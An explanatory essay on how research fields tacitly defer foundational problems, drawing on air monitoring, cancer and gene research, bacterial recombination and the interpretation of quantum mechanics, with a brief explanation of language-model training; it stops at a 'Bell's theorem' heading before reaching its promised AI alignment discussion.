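# Foundational problems that research fields set aside, and what AI alignment research leaves open

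## How a research field sets a problem aside

Every research field has unanswered questions, and most of them can wait. A few are foundational, meaning that the field's methods or claims would have to change if the answer came out differently. Historians and sociologists of science have documented fields that stopped working on a foundational question without solving it, often without anyone deciding to stop. Critics suspect that the same is now happening in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

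Air monitoring around oil refineries and chemical plants is a small example from outside AI. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the early 2000s US regulators measured general air quality by collecting a twenty-four-hour sample every sixth day. Louisiana, one of only two states with legal standards for the individual chemicals, wrote those standards as eight-hour or annual averages. People living beside the plants worried instead about the minutes when a plant flares off gas or has an accident. Some of them took their own samples with a cheap device called the "bucket", which collects air over a few minutes. In 2001 activists announced that a bucket sample near a refinery in New Sarpy contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Experts rejected such claims because a sample taken over a few minutes can't properly be compared with a standard that is an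 average over hours or a year. They were right about that, but whether peaks or averages do more harm to health is an open question, and defining the standard as an average assumes an answer to it.

That question is a foundational problem for air monitoring. A problem is foundational when a field's methods or claims depend on its answer, whether or not anyone works on it. Deferring such a problem means leaving it unsolved while continuing the work that depends on it.

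In explicit deferral, somebody says the problem is being set aside and gives a reason or names a condition for coming back to it. Isaac Newton did this with gravity in 1713, when he wrote that he had not yet been able to find its cause from the phenomena and would not make one up. In tacit deferral, nobody announces anything, because the methods assume the problem away. In Louisiana, the sampling schedule set aside the question of peaks without any official having to declare it closed.

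A reader of Newton knows what he left unexplained and can object, as Leibniz did. But someone who learns air monitoring from the manual learns how to take a twenty-four-hour sample and may never hear that a question was set aside.

### Do-able problems

The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories in the 1980s, offers part of the explanation for how a field can set a problem aside without anyone intending to. In a 1987 article, she argued that a research problem is "do-able" only when the work fits together at three levels at once: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider world of funders, colleagues, journals and companies. (Fujimura called this fit "alignment", a use of the word unrelated to AI.) An experiment that works in principle is not do-able in a laboratory that lacks the skills for it, or if no funder wants it, even when the laboratory could run it tomorrow.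 A problem's importance makes it more do-able only so far as it persuades someone at the third level.

A year later, Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* traced what happened when one group of scientists began to supply do-able problems in bulk. They packaged the oncogene theory, which holds that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, with recombinant DNA technology, a set of standard tools for cutting, copying and moving genes. The package came with questions that the new tools could investigate, that existing laboratories could take up fairly cheaply, and that satisfied the audiences that mattered. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects, worth $5.5 million. By 1987 it was funding 648, worth $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983, but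 relabelling is unlikely to explain much of it.

Time pressure had the same effect. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that "the whole structure of science is pushing for quick results" and that funders would turn down anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

Standard tools save effort by removing decisions. The biologist Walter Gilbert once gave a DNA-sequencing project to a student with no sequencing experience, who worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months; within a decade machines did such work routinely. Fujimura writes that conventional tools make some steps "taken-for-granted" so that scientists can concentrate on the others. This is mostly good, since no laboratory could function if its members constantly reconsidered every step. But the gene probes that oncogene researchers sent to other laboratories embodied particular hypotheses about what causes cancer,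 so laboratories that ordered the probes received those hypotheses too.

The oncogene case shows that money and people can move to one approach without anyone refuting the others. The oncogene researchers were not necessarily wrong, since the cancer drugs trastuzumab and imatinib both act on the products of oncogenes. Sahra Gibbon, who co-wrote *Undone Science*, did fieldwork between 1999 and 2006 at a British breast cancer charity whose volunteers raised money largely for genetic research. Research on environmental causes of the disease remained marginal, and very few of the volunteers thought it was their place to suggest topics to scientists.

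Tools can also change the problem itself. A proxy problem is an easier, measurable problem that researchers work on in place of the original one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes its example from the search for solid-state electrolytes, solid materials that carry ions inside a battery. A useful electrolyte has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it meets other materials, and be something a factory can make. Conductivity is the convenient target, so people choose to optimise that, and an AI system put to work on the search simply inherits the choice. (Alignment researchers face a similar charge, that they look for their keys under the streetlight.)

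### Staying with a problem and leaving it

Do-ability explains which problems researchers take up better than it explains which they drop. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn treated the two together in a 1978 article, "Problem Retention and Problem Change in Science". As his title implies, why scientists stay with a problem needs explaining as much as why they leave one. A scientist who keeps to one problem for twenty years may be devoted to it, or may find it too difficult to switch.

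Later work offers some evidence for both possibilities. Gautheron (2023) found that the effort required to learn a new area affected how physicists shifted their research. The study also compared two kinds of social capital, and found that physicists with more "diversity" tended to change interests more, while those with more "power" tended to keep stable agendas. If that holds elsewhere, the people best placed to redirect a field may be the least likely to change direction. But *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that turned the field towards deep learning, and found that researchers who persisted with their existing line of work could lose impact.

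Many scientists hardly choose their specialty. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a blog post by a former researcher who now interviews scientists as a journalist, describes young academics applying wherever they had the qualifications and perhaps a contact, with interest in the topic "at best a distant third". This is one person's observation, but it fits the other evidence here. If nobody advertises jobs on a problem, it will lose its researchers within an academic generation, even if no one has judged it unimportant.

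*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that a discipline cannot exist until its members agree on which problems to work on and how. The same agreement then makes their choices more conservative, and they crowd into well-known areas.

It is unclear how strong this evidence is. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews the whole literature and lists what it has not settled: how hard it is to enter or switch topics, why certain topics bring rewards, and why scientists' stated motives differ from their observed behaviour. The last gap is a problem for any account that relies on interviews, including Fujimura's.

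The study of problem choice has itself been somewhat neglected. In Robert Merton's 1938 book on science in seventeenth-century England, the part on Puritanism became famous, but the part on how interest shifted between sciences and problems drew less attention. Zuckerman (1989), in *The Other Merton Thesis*, partly attributes this to the lack of a "cognitive constituency", roughly a group of researchers waiting to use the work.

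### Undone science and uncomfortable knowledge

The pressures described so far come from inside science, but Frickel and colleagues look at neglected research from outside. They use "undone science" to mean research that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that social movements or other civil society groups think is worth doing. Residents near a refinery, for example, may think a known gap in knowledge deserves study, while a research community thinks the same gap isn't worth pursuing.

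Some undone science cannot be done. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, argued that governments should treat chlorinated industrial chemicals as a single class and phase out most uses. Regulators and industry preferred to judge each substance separately. Campaigners replied that there were tens of thousands of these substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands counting by-products and breakdown products, and that nobody had the money or the technical means to examine them all. Case-by-case testing could never be finished, although it appeared to be making slow progress, and Frickel and colleagues argue that the regulatory system hid this impossibility. A 2001 treaty phased out twelve chlorinated pollutants, each judged on its own record, but thousands of others stayed unregulated.

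When a field tacitly defers a problem, its researchers often stay busy and produce individually sound results. It takes a separate argument to see that no amount of such work will solve the problem.

Rayner (2012), in *Uncomfortable knowledge*, asks what institutions do when the missing piece is in plain view. To act at all, an institution needs a simplified and self-consistent picture of the world, and its members have to keep out whatever contradicts the picture. Rayner names four strategies for doing so, all of them implicit:

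- Denial is refusing to take the information in, even when outsiders press it.
- Dismissal is hearing it and rejecting it as wrong or irrelevant. The response to the bucket samples comes close to this.
- Diversion is starting some other activity that draws attention away from the issue, such as a further inquiry.
- Displacement is managing a stand-in, for instance a computer model, in place of the thing the stand-in represents.

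Of Rayner's strategies, displacement is the one to watch for in research, because it occurs when a proxy problem replaces the original. The scheme fits foundational problems imperfectly, since Rayner writes about knowledge that an institution would rather not have, whereas a foundational problem is usually a lack of knowledge. Knowing that the lack exists can be uncomfortable, however. The strategies don't require bad faith, because people have to simplify in order to act, and they do it without noticing.

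### Four signs of tacit deferral

Since nobody announces a tacit deferral, an observer has to infer it from traces. Four are worth looking for:

1. Researchers in the field once called the problem central, in founding papers, early textbooks or statements of what the field was for.
2. Current methods assume the problem away. They work, or their results mean what people take them to mean, only if the problem has a particular answer.
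3. Papers rarely state that assumption.
4. Few people work on the problem.

These signs are evidence, and a case can be real without showing all of them. In the Louisiana example, the assumption is built into the method, and there was little credible research on how emissions affect the neighbours' health. But mostly residents and their allies pressed the question of peaks, and nothing in the case suggests that monitoring experts had ever treated it as central. The case is therefore a clear example of undone science but a weaker example of a field dropping its own question. Early statements by the field's own members are valuable because they counter the obvious defence that critics are importing a problem nobody in the field ever had.

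An unstated assumption is the hardest sign of a set-aside problem to interpret. Chemists leave the existence of atoms unstated in their papers because the case for atoms is overwhelming and anyone can look it up. An unstated assumption is suspicious only when a search for the supporting argument finds none, or finds one that the field's members would no longer defend.

### Why an empty research area proves little

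When a field sets a problem aside, the easiest sign to find is that few people work on it. This sign is also the easiest to misuse, because people stop working on problems for other reasons too. Nobody serious tries to square the circle with ruler and compass, because Ferdinand von Lindemann solved that problem in 1882 by proving it impossible. Other problems disappear when the theory around them changes. Physicists stopped trying to measure the Earth's motion through the ether once Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. Others turn out to be badly posed. It makes no sense to ask how many centimetres of one person's height come from genes and how many from upbringing, although one can ask how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences.

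A problem may also become less central to a field without disappearing. Classical astronomers cared more and more about precision in planetary orbits. Agassi (1981) observes in *The choice of scientific problems* that this concern survives, but at the margin and for a different purpose, because Einstein changed the standing of the Newtonian mechanics behind it. Counting the people who work on orbits today would not show whether astronomers had neglected the problem.

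The opposite mistake is to assume that an approach has been shown to fail because few researchers work on it. Neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain, attracted perhaps a few hundred researchers worldwide in the early 1970s, after prominent figures in AI had called the leading design fundamentally flawed. By the end of the 1980s there were several thousand. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) reports a survey of 720 of them. Those who had entered before the field was respectable gave more weight to intellectual interest than later arrivals did, and less to funding, the opinions of leading researchers and the chance of recognition. The sample came from people publishing in 1988 and 1989, so it leaves out those who gave up while the field was unpopular, and fields that never recovered do not get surveys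 of this kind. The example still shows that researchers can abandon an approach that later works.

So it helps to find out why researchers stopped working on a problem. If there was a proof, an experiment or a better theory, the field has probably finished with the problem. If the only reasons one can find are a new tool, a change in what funders wanted or a generation of researchers who chose other topics, the field more likely deferred it.

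### Alignment and how language models are trained

Alignment research has to deal with systems that nobody programs in the ordinary sense. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and software agents, is a neural network that uses a vast collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model imitates text well but has no settled inclination to help anyone. Developers then fine-tune it on human preferences. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well on that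 prediction. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the general method of strengthening behaviour that earns a reward. Here the reward is the second model's score; in further training it is often success at a task that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that passes a set of tests. Developers never write the model's goals into it directly, so they have to infer what it has learned to pursue from its further behaviour or from its weights.

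## Biology: mating in bacteria and the genes few people study

For about seventy years, biologists assumed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two. In March 1946 Joshua Lederberg, a medical student, arrived at Yale to work with Edward Tatum. He mixed strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that could not grow without certain added nutrients. By early May he had found that a few of their descendants needed none of these nutrients, so they must have combined genes from different parents. Geneticists call this recombination, and it is the closest thing bacteria have to sex.

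Forty years later, Lederberg and a sociologist, Harriet Zuckerman, tried to work out why nobody had found recombination in bacteria sooner. In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986), they call a discovery postmature if it came later than it could have. Scientists at the earlier date must have had good enough methods, been able to understand the discovery in the terms they then used, and been able to appreciate what followed from it. The opposite is a premature discovery, such as Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, which biologists ignored for thirty-five years after 1865. Historians can observe that people ignored Mendel, but Zuckerman and Lederberg admit that it is "retrospective conjecture" to claim somebody could have found recombination decades before 1946.

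### Why nobody looked for sex in bacteria

In the 1870s the botanist Ferdinand Cohn argued that each kind of bacterium keeps one fixed form. He classed them all as Schizomycetes, or "fission fungi", a name that implied they reproduce by splitting. Then in 1881 Robert Koch introduced a simple way to grow a pure culture of a single strain. After that, bacteriologists assumed that any culture that varied was contaminated. Medical microbiology depended on this strictness, but the strictness also made experiments on variation seem error-prone and slightly disreputable, and few scientists choose a problem known for results that nobody can repeat.

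Many biologists also thought bacteria too primitive to have distinct genes. Bacteriologists and geneticists might have corrected them, but bacteriologists mostly studied disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms, in which they could easily see the results of a cross.

Martinus Beijerinck, who led a school of microbiologists at Delft in the early twentieth century, had few of these excuses. He rejected the doctrine that bacteria never vary, followed the new research on plant mutations and hybrids, and developed culture methods that anticipated the ones Lederberg needed. But he too believed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and he never tested that belief. His case suggests that this shared assumption delayed the discovery more than the lack of tools or the gap between disciplines did.

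This looks like tacit deferral, since the standard method and even the name of the group were based on the assumption that bacteria don't mate. One sign of tacit deferral is missing, though, because Zuckerman and Lederberg cite no early bacteriologist who had called the question of mating central.

By the 1940s the question of whether bacteria mate had become harder to ignore. Evolutionary biologists had begun to treat sex as a product of evolution, which made organisms without it interesting. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty identified DNA as the substance that could turn a harmless strain of pneumonia bacteria into a dangerous one, which raised the question of how genes move between bacteria.

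Failure would also have done Lederberg little harm. A search that found no recombination would have proved nothing and been hard to publish, so it would have been a poor choice for a doctoral thesis, but as a medical student he didn't need a thesis. Tatum had several other projects running, and this one was cheap. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude that the people who take on risky problems are mostly well-established scientists and people on the margins who have little to lose yet.

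Lederberg was a source for the paper's account of his own work, and its conclusion flatters him because it implies that he saw what two generations had missed. To guard against this bias, his memories were checked against documents from the time and other people's testimony. These can establish when he planned the experiment and what he had read, but not what an earlier scientist would have found. The paper's evidence that the work was technically feasible by 1908 is that C. H. Browning used drug resistance to mark bacteria that year, but he worked on a different organism and got a negative result. The paper also reports that the 1946 techniques reveal recombination in only about 5% of *E. coli* strains, so someone who had tried earlier with a randomly chosen strain would probably have found nothing and strengthened the dogma. A delay of ten or fifteen years is therefore easier to believe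 than one of nearly forty. The explanation of why people didn't look is more secure, since much of it rests on published doctrine.

### Which human genes get studied

*E. coli* K-12, the strain in which Lederberg and Tatum found recombination, became one of the most studied organisms in biology. Yet *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* reports that about 1,600 of the strain's genes, roughly a third, still lack experimental evidence of what they do. The human genome has a similar problem, which researchers have measured in detail. They have had a nearly complete list of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes since 2001, so they can count the papers about each one.

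Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data to try to predict those counts. They began with 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene and its products, leaving out its history and any known link to disease. They fitted a statistical model to 90% of the genes and used it to rank the rest. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

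| Information in the model | What it predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 430 features of the gene | Number of papers | 0.64 |
| The 15 most useful features alone | Number of papers | 0.61 |
| 430 features, plus the year of the first paper on the gene | Number of papers | 0.75 |
| 430 features, plus the number of papers on related genes in other species | Number of papers | 0.87 |
| Known links to disease alone | US federal health research funding | 0.43 |
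| Features of the gene and early work on related genes | US federal health research funding | 0.70 |

The fifteen features include the length of the gene, how much of its product cells make, and how many tissues contain that product. Biologists had already suspected all of them of making a gene easier or harder to study with older methods. Some also record how badly people tolerate mutations in the gene, which is a rough measure of its importance as well as of convenience. The figure of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from using attention to a gene in mice, flies or yeast to predict attention to its human relative. The funding figures are more informative, because a gene's physical traits and early animal research predicted spending on it much better than existing knowledge of its role in disease did.

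Past research also strongly influences which genes scientists study. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Thomas Stoeger told The New York Times (2018) that people who work on such genes have a head start, because anyone who picks a different gene must first build the tools to study it. Stoeger and colleagues found that the favoured genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied genes to show certain genetic signs of importance, but received about thirteen times the attention.

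The imbalance has hardly changed since. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient would approach 1 if a single protein received all the attention, and it was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports a similar pattern in early research on the virus, which passed over human genes identified as relevant in genome-wide data unless the genes had already been studied for other reasons.

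Young scientists have good reason to study popular genes. Doctoral students and postdocs who focused on poorly characterised genes were 50% less likely to become independent researchers, according to Northwestern University's *Human Genes* (2018), a press release on the Stoeger study. The study counted people as independent once they had been last author, usually the head of the laboratory, on at least two papers with colleagues. Nearly all of the disadvantage fell on those working on the least-studied fifth of genes, and people who worked on moderately popular genes did about as well as those who worked on famous ones. This is only a correlation, since students on obscure genes may have differed in other ways, such as where they trained. Papers supported by federal grants for exploratory or innovative research were about as concentrated on a few genes as the rest of the literature, with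 5% of genes accounting for half of it.

### Where the neglected genes drop out

Many modern experiments test nearly every gene at once, yet some genes are still neglected. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) checked whether the experiments miss these genes, the scientists who run them leave the genes out of their papers, or later scientists don't follow up on them.

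In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change at least once, and 161 of them appeared in the titles and abstracts of the resulting papers. That ratio means little on its own, because 18,295 is almost every protein-coding gene and an abstract has no room for a long list. The 161 genes, however, were far better studied than the full set, which was about as well studied as the average gene. This held even when Richardson and colleagues took only one gene at random from each abstract. Later papers citing the studies also concentrated mostly on well-studied genes. So the experiments detect neglected genes, but scientists drop them somewhere between getting the results and writing the paper.

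The best numerical predictor of whether authors would name a gene was the number of papers already published about it. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether the repository Addgene stocked a plasmid for it, a small ring of DNA that carries the gene ready for use. Having a plasmid available makes a gene a more do-able problem, although Richardson and colleagues suspect that laboratories also make plasmids for genes because they already study them.

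Appearing in one abstract doesn't guarantee that a gene will be studied further. According to *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022), 86% of human genes had appeared in at least one title or abstract by 2018. But of 3,943 genes counted as recent arrivals between 2010 and 2018, 42% did not appear again in those years. Forty others received about a fifth of the attention given to recent arrivals. These included *FTO*, which is strongly linked to obesity, and *C9orf72*, which is linked to dementia, so a newly studied gene can attract attention if its medical importance is striking enough.

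The missing knowledge about thousands of unstudied genes is foundational because it weakens methods that other biologists rely on. Researchers often interpret a new experiment by looking up the genes it flagged in databases and searching for a common theme. Scientists have known since the 1960s that cancer involves the cell division cycle, but Stoeger and Amaral report that this standard method could reliably recover the connection only from the late 2000s, because researchers had actively investigated so few genes before then.

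### What a risky project pays

The penalty for working on little-studied topics can be measured in citations as well as careers. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used 6.4 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals when they appeared in the same article. Of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated a known pair, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, although untried pairs outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 at the start of the period and by 188 to 1 at the end.

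Papers that took more risk did better on average. Over three years, papers with only known links received 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. But a risky project is more likely to produce no paper at all, so Foster and colleagues compared expected rewards:

expected citations = chance of getting a paper × average citations per paper

A new-link project is worth the risk only if its chance of success is at least 0.76 (8.38 ÷ 11.00) times that of a conservative project. For a new-chemical project, the ratio is 0.65. If 80% of conservative projects ended in a paper, for instance, a scientist would need about 61% of new-link projects and 52% of new-chemical projects to succeed to break even.

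The authors think the real odds are worse than that. Jacob Foster, quoted in *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), called innovative research "a gamble whose payoff, on average, does not justify the risk". This may well be right, but it rests on a guess, because failed projects leave no papers to count. The study also measures risk by whether two chemicals appear together in an abstract for the first time, which can happen by accident and is a much smaller step than reopening a basic question.

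Some scientists gamble anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they want lasting recognition. Winners of 137 prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than their colleagues in the decades before the award. The difference was small in absolute terms, though, and a list of prizewinners leaves out everyone whose gamble failed. James Evans, a coauthor, argued in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* for funding people instead of projects so that they can spread risk across several lines of work, which was roughly Tatum's position in 1946.

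Researchers who study obscure genes, however, don't seem to be penalized in citations. Since the mid-2000s, papers on newly highlighted genes have been about twice as likely as others to become highly cited, and Stoeger and Amaral found no sign that their citations depended more on chance. Richardson and colleagues also found that papers on less-studied genes tend to collect more citations, though a reviewer of *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* suggested that popular genes may simply attract more poor papers that nobody cites. A more likely disadvantage is the time spent making tools before there is anything to publish, which would hurt students on short contracts most, but none of these studies tested that.

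### Whether the neglected genes were worth studying

Biologists' attention, then, follows tools and precedent more closely than known links to disease. How much harm this does depends on what the ignored genes do. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, partly tested their importance by reducing the activity of fruit-fly genes of unknown function that humans share. At first, 162 of 358 such genes seemed essential for survival, but some of the fly lines turned out to have a separate defect. After the team discarded those lines, 62 of the remaining 260 genes were essential, or 24%. Further tests linked some of the others to fertility, movement and resistance to stress. However, the team had chosen genes shared by at least 80% of sequenced animal species, which already suggested that they were important.

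Studying neglected human genes has led to individual successes. *C1orf106* had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up for years. When researchers did, they found that the gene helps regulate the junctions between cells in the body's linings.

The neglect also has a more charitable explanation. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes tended to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, and their median activity was about a quarter that of the most-studied genes. Natural selection had also constrained their proteins somewhat less, though it was still clearly preserving them. Some of these genes may be less vital, and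 many are probably harder to study in mice or flies. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the data, because low activity makes a gene difficult to detect and may also mean that it has a narrower function.

We can't say that the neglect was a mistake without knowing what the same people and money would have produced if spent on the neglected genes, and nobody has assigned scientists to genes at random. Richardson and colleagues suggest a much smaller trial, in which papers would name in their abstracts genes chosen at random from their results. This could show whether a mention is enough to get other researchers to study a gene, but not whether those researchers would have done better to stay with the genes they knew.

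## Physics: what quantum mechanics means

Quantum mechanics is the theory of matter and light at very small scales. Physicists have relied on it for a century, and it has passed every experimental test, but they have never agreed on what it describes. Its founders argued about this in the 1920s. After 1945, physics courses in the United States largely left out the debate, and for several decades working on the question could damage a physicist's career.

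### The measurement problem

An electron has a property called spin. When physicists measure it along a vertical axis, they always find one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement they describe the electron with a wave function, written ψ, which can combine both possibilities equally. Such a combination is a superposition:

ψ = (1/√2) up + (1/√2) down

In 1926 Max Born proposed a rule that squares the numbers in front to get probabilities, and experiments agree with it. Here (1/√2)² = 1/2, so each result has a probability of one half, and about 500 out of 1,000 electrons in this state will come out up.

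The difficulty appears when physicists apply the same theory to the detector, which also consists of atoms. Between measurements, the wave function changes according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. The equation leaves nothing to chance, and it never turns a superposition into just one of its parts. Suppose a detector's pointer swings left for an up electron and right for a down one. For the electron above, the equation gives:

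(1/√2) (up, pointer left) + (1/√2) (down, pointer right)

Now the pointer is in the superposition too. Nothing in this expression selects one side, yet anyone who looks at the pointer finds it on the left or on the right. To account for this, most textbooks add a rule that a measurement makes the wave function "collapse" to a single result, with Born's probabilities. But a measurement is only another physical interaction, and the measurement problem is that the rule doesn't specify which interactions count as measurements, when the collapse happens, or why this electron came out up and the next one down.

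What quantum mechanics means is still an open question. In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and asked which interpretation they favoured. More than 1,100 replied. The table gives their main answers, as reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

| Interpretation | What happens to the electron and the pointer | Share of replies |
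|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | The electron has no definite spin until a measurement produces one; the detector belongs to the everyday, classical world | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function only represents someone's information, and collapse is an update of that information | 17% |
| Many worlds | Both results happen, in separate branches of the universe, and nothing collapses | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have definite positions, which a wave guides, and these determine the result | 7% |
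| Spontaneous collapse | Wave functions occasionally collapse by themselves, and do so very quickly in large objects such as pointers | 4% |
| Relational | The result is a fact about the relation between two systems, not about the electron alone | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Even the Copenhagen supporters disagreed, with 29% saying that the wave function represents something real and 63% that it is just information. The survey probably understates how many physicists have no view, because the response rate was around 7% and people who care about the question are more likely to answer. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that opinion is divided at every career stage, which gives little reason to expect agreement once the older physicists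 retire.

The measurement problem is unusual among foundational problems because most of the field's methods don't depend on the answer, so physicists could easily defer it. Every interpretation in the table gives the same predictions as Born's rule, except spontaneous collapse, which predicts tiny deviations that experimenters can look for. The answer does matter for claims about the world, such as whether chance is fundamental and whether there is only one universe.

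### How American teaching changed

Robert Oppenheimer taught quantum mechanics at Berkeley in the 1930s as a partly philosophical subject. The historian David Kaiser reports in *Quantum Legacies* (2020) that nearly 20% of the material in the notes from Oppenheimer's 1939 course concerned interpretation. Doctoral students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) kept shared notebooks of the questions their oral examiners asked, which in the 1930s included questions about the nature of observation in quantum mechanics. But in 1953 a student who had prepared from the old entries complained that the time spent on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam".

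Meanwhile, the number of students had soared because the US government wanted physicists for the Cold War. Kaiser (2020) noted in a lecture at MIT that doctorates in physics grew about twice as fast as those in all other fields combined. Oppenheimer had taught about two dozen students at a time. By the mid-1950s a first-year graduate course typically had forty to sixty, and at Berkeley and MIT more than a hundred. Calculations are much quicker to mark than essays about causality, and Stanford's physicists once considered true-or-false exams.

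Kaiser collected lecture notes from 1950s courses of different sizes. Courses with three times as many students spent one-fifth the share of their time on conceptual puzzles. At Duke University in 1950, Lothar Nordheim had a dozen students and began asking them in the first lecture what quantum mechanics meant for causality. Freeman Dyson, who had nearly three times as many at Cornell, told the class he wouldn't follow the set textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

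Homework and exams also came to include more questions that required written answers. Between 1949 and 1979, American physicists published 33 textbooks for first-year graduate courses, containing 6,261 problems. About 10% of these problems asked for an answer in words, but the proportion in new books rose to almost half after enrolments collapsed around 1970. Stanford admitted 37 physics graduate students in 1969 and 18 in 1970. In its 1972 exam, 40% of the problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the proportion in the previous decade.

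The need for thesis topics affected research too. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go Roland Good, a young theorist interested in the foundations of quantum theory. The head of department had no complaint about Good's teaching or productivity, but wanted junior staff whose research would supply doctoral projects "not unduly difficult or too time-consuming". In Fujimura's terms, Good's problems weren't do-able for a department with more than two hundred graduate students.

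Some of this deferral was explicit. Richard Feynman told his graduate class that questions of interpretation were "not necessary for the further development of physics". The deferral was tacit for the many students who learned from Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949), which had excellent calculation problems but only a few pages on interpretation. One reviewer, a former student of Oppenheimer's, worried that Schiff passed over the philosophical issues so fast "that the student never has a chance to gauge their depth".

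### How much class size explains

Kaiser's explanation is that large classes pushed teachers towards material they could easily teach and mark. The problem was still unsolved in the 1950s, so a solution cannot explain the change. Other historians have argued that physicists learned on wartime weapons projects to calculate results and leave philosophy alone. That must be part of the explanation, but Nordheim had been a section chief at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium, and still taught the puzzles. Kaiser also checked whether demand from industry was responsible, and found no correlation between the kind of course people took and the kind of job they got.

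The evidence that class size mattered is suggestive but fairly thin. The lecture notes come from only about ten courses. For most of these, Kaiser estimated enrolment from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later, though his estimates matched the enrolment records in the four cases where they survived. In the lecture he warned that the threefold and fivefold figures "should be read with grains of salt". Professors also differ in taste, and they were not randomly assigned to large or small classes.

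Textbook sales are even weaker evidence. David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) received reviews as good as Schiff's and spent far longer on concepts. The Schrödinger equation first appears on page 191, compared with page 21 in Schiff's book. Schiff's had reached a third edition by 1968, while no publisher reissued Bohm's until 1989. However, Bohm had refused to name names to a congressional committee investigating communists. Princeton forced him out within months of publication, and he left the country, so it's impossible to tell how the book would have done if he had kept his job.

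The reversal after 1970 supports Kaiser's case, since teachers brought back discussion questions soon after classes shrank. But the cuts that shrank the classes coincided with the Vietnam War and a wider revolt against military science, which may have changed what students and teachers wanted to discuss. Comparisons with other countries are stronger evidence. Kaiser found the same pattern in Britain and the Soviet Union, which had their own enrolment booms. In France, West Germany and Austria, which had no large boom, textbooks kept their long chapters on interpretation. Class size probably contributed to the change in teaching, but these data can't show how much. A better test would compare notes from the same professors teaching both small and large classes.

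Textbooks have since become less uniform. Among 42 of the best-known, from the 1930s to recent years, books from before 1980 show 83% agreement on average with the propositions that most of the 42 endorse, and later books show 68%. The later dissenters don't agree on an alternative. About four in five of the 42 teach that measurement collapses the wave function, three reject the idea, and four, including Schiff's, never mention it.

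Students can hold an interpretation of quantum mechanics even when their course doesn't teach one. Baily and Finkelstein (2014), in *Teaching Quantum Interpretations*, compared three courses for engineers at the University of Colorado. One instructor taught that electrons are always localised particles, another taught that they are spread-out waves, and the third mostly avoided the issue and concentrated on calculation. Students were then asked whether an unobserved electron in an atom has a definite but unknown position. The most common answer in all three courses was that it does, including in the course on waves, where the instructor had said little about interpretation when teaching atoms. Without explicit teaching, many students apparently kept the picture they had brought from everyday life, which few of the 42 textbooks would support.

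### Bell's theorem

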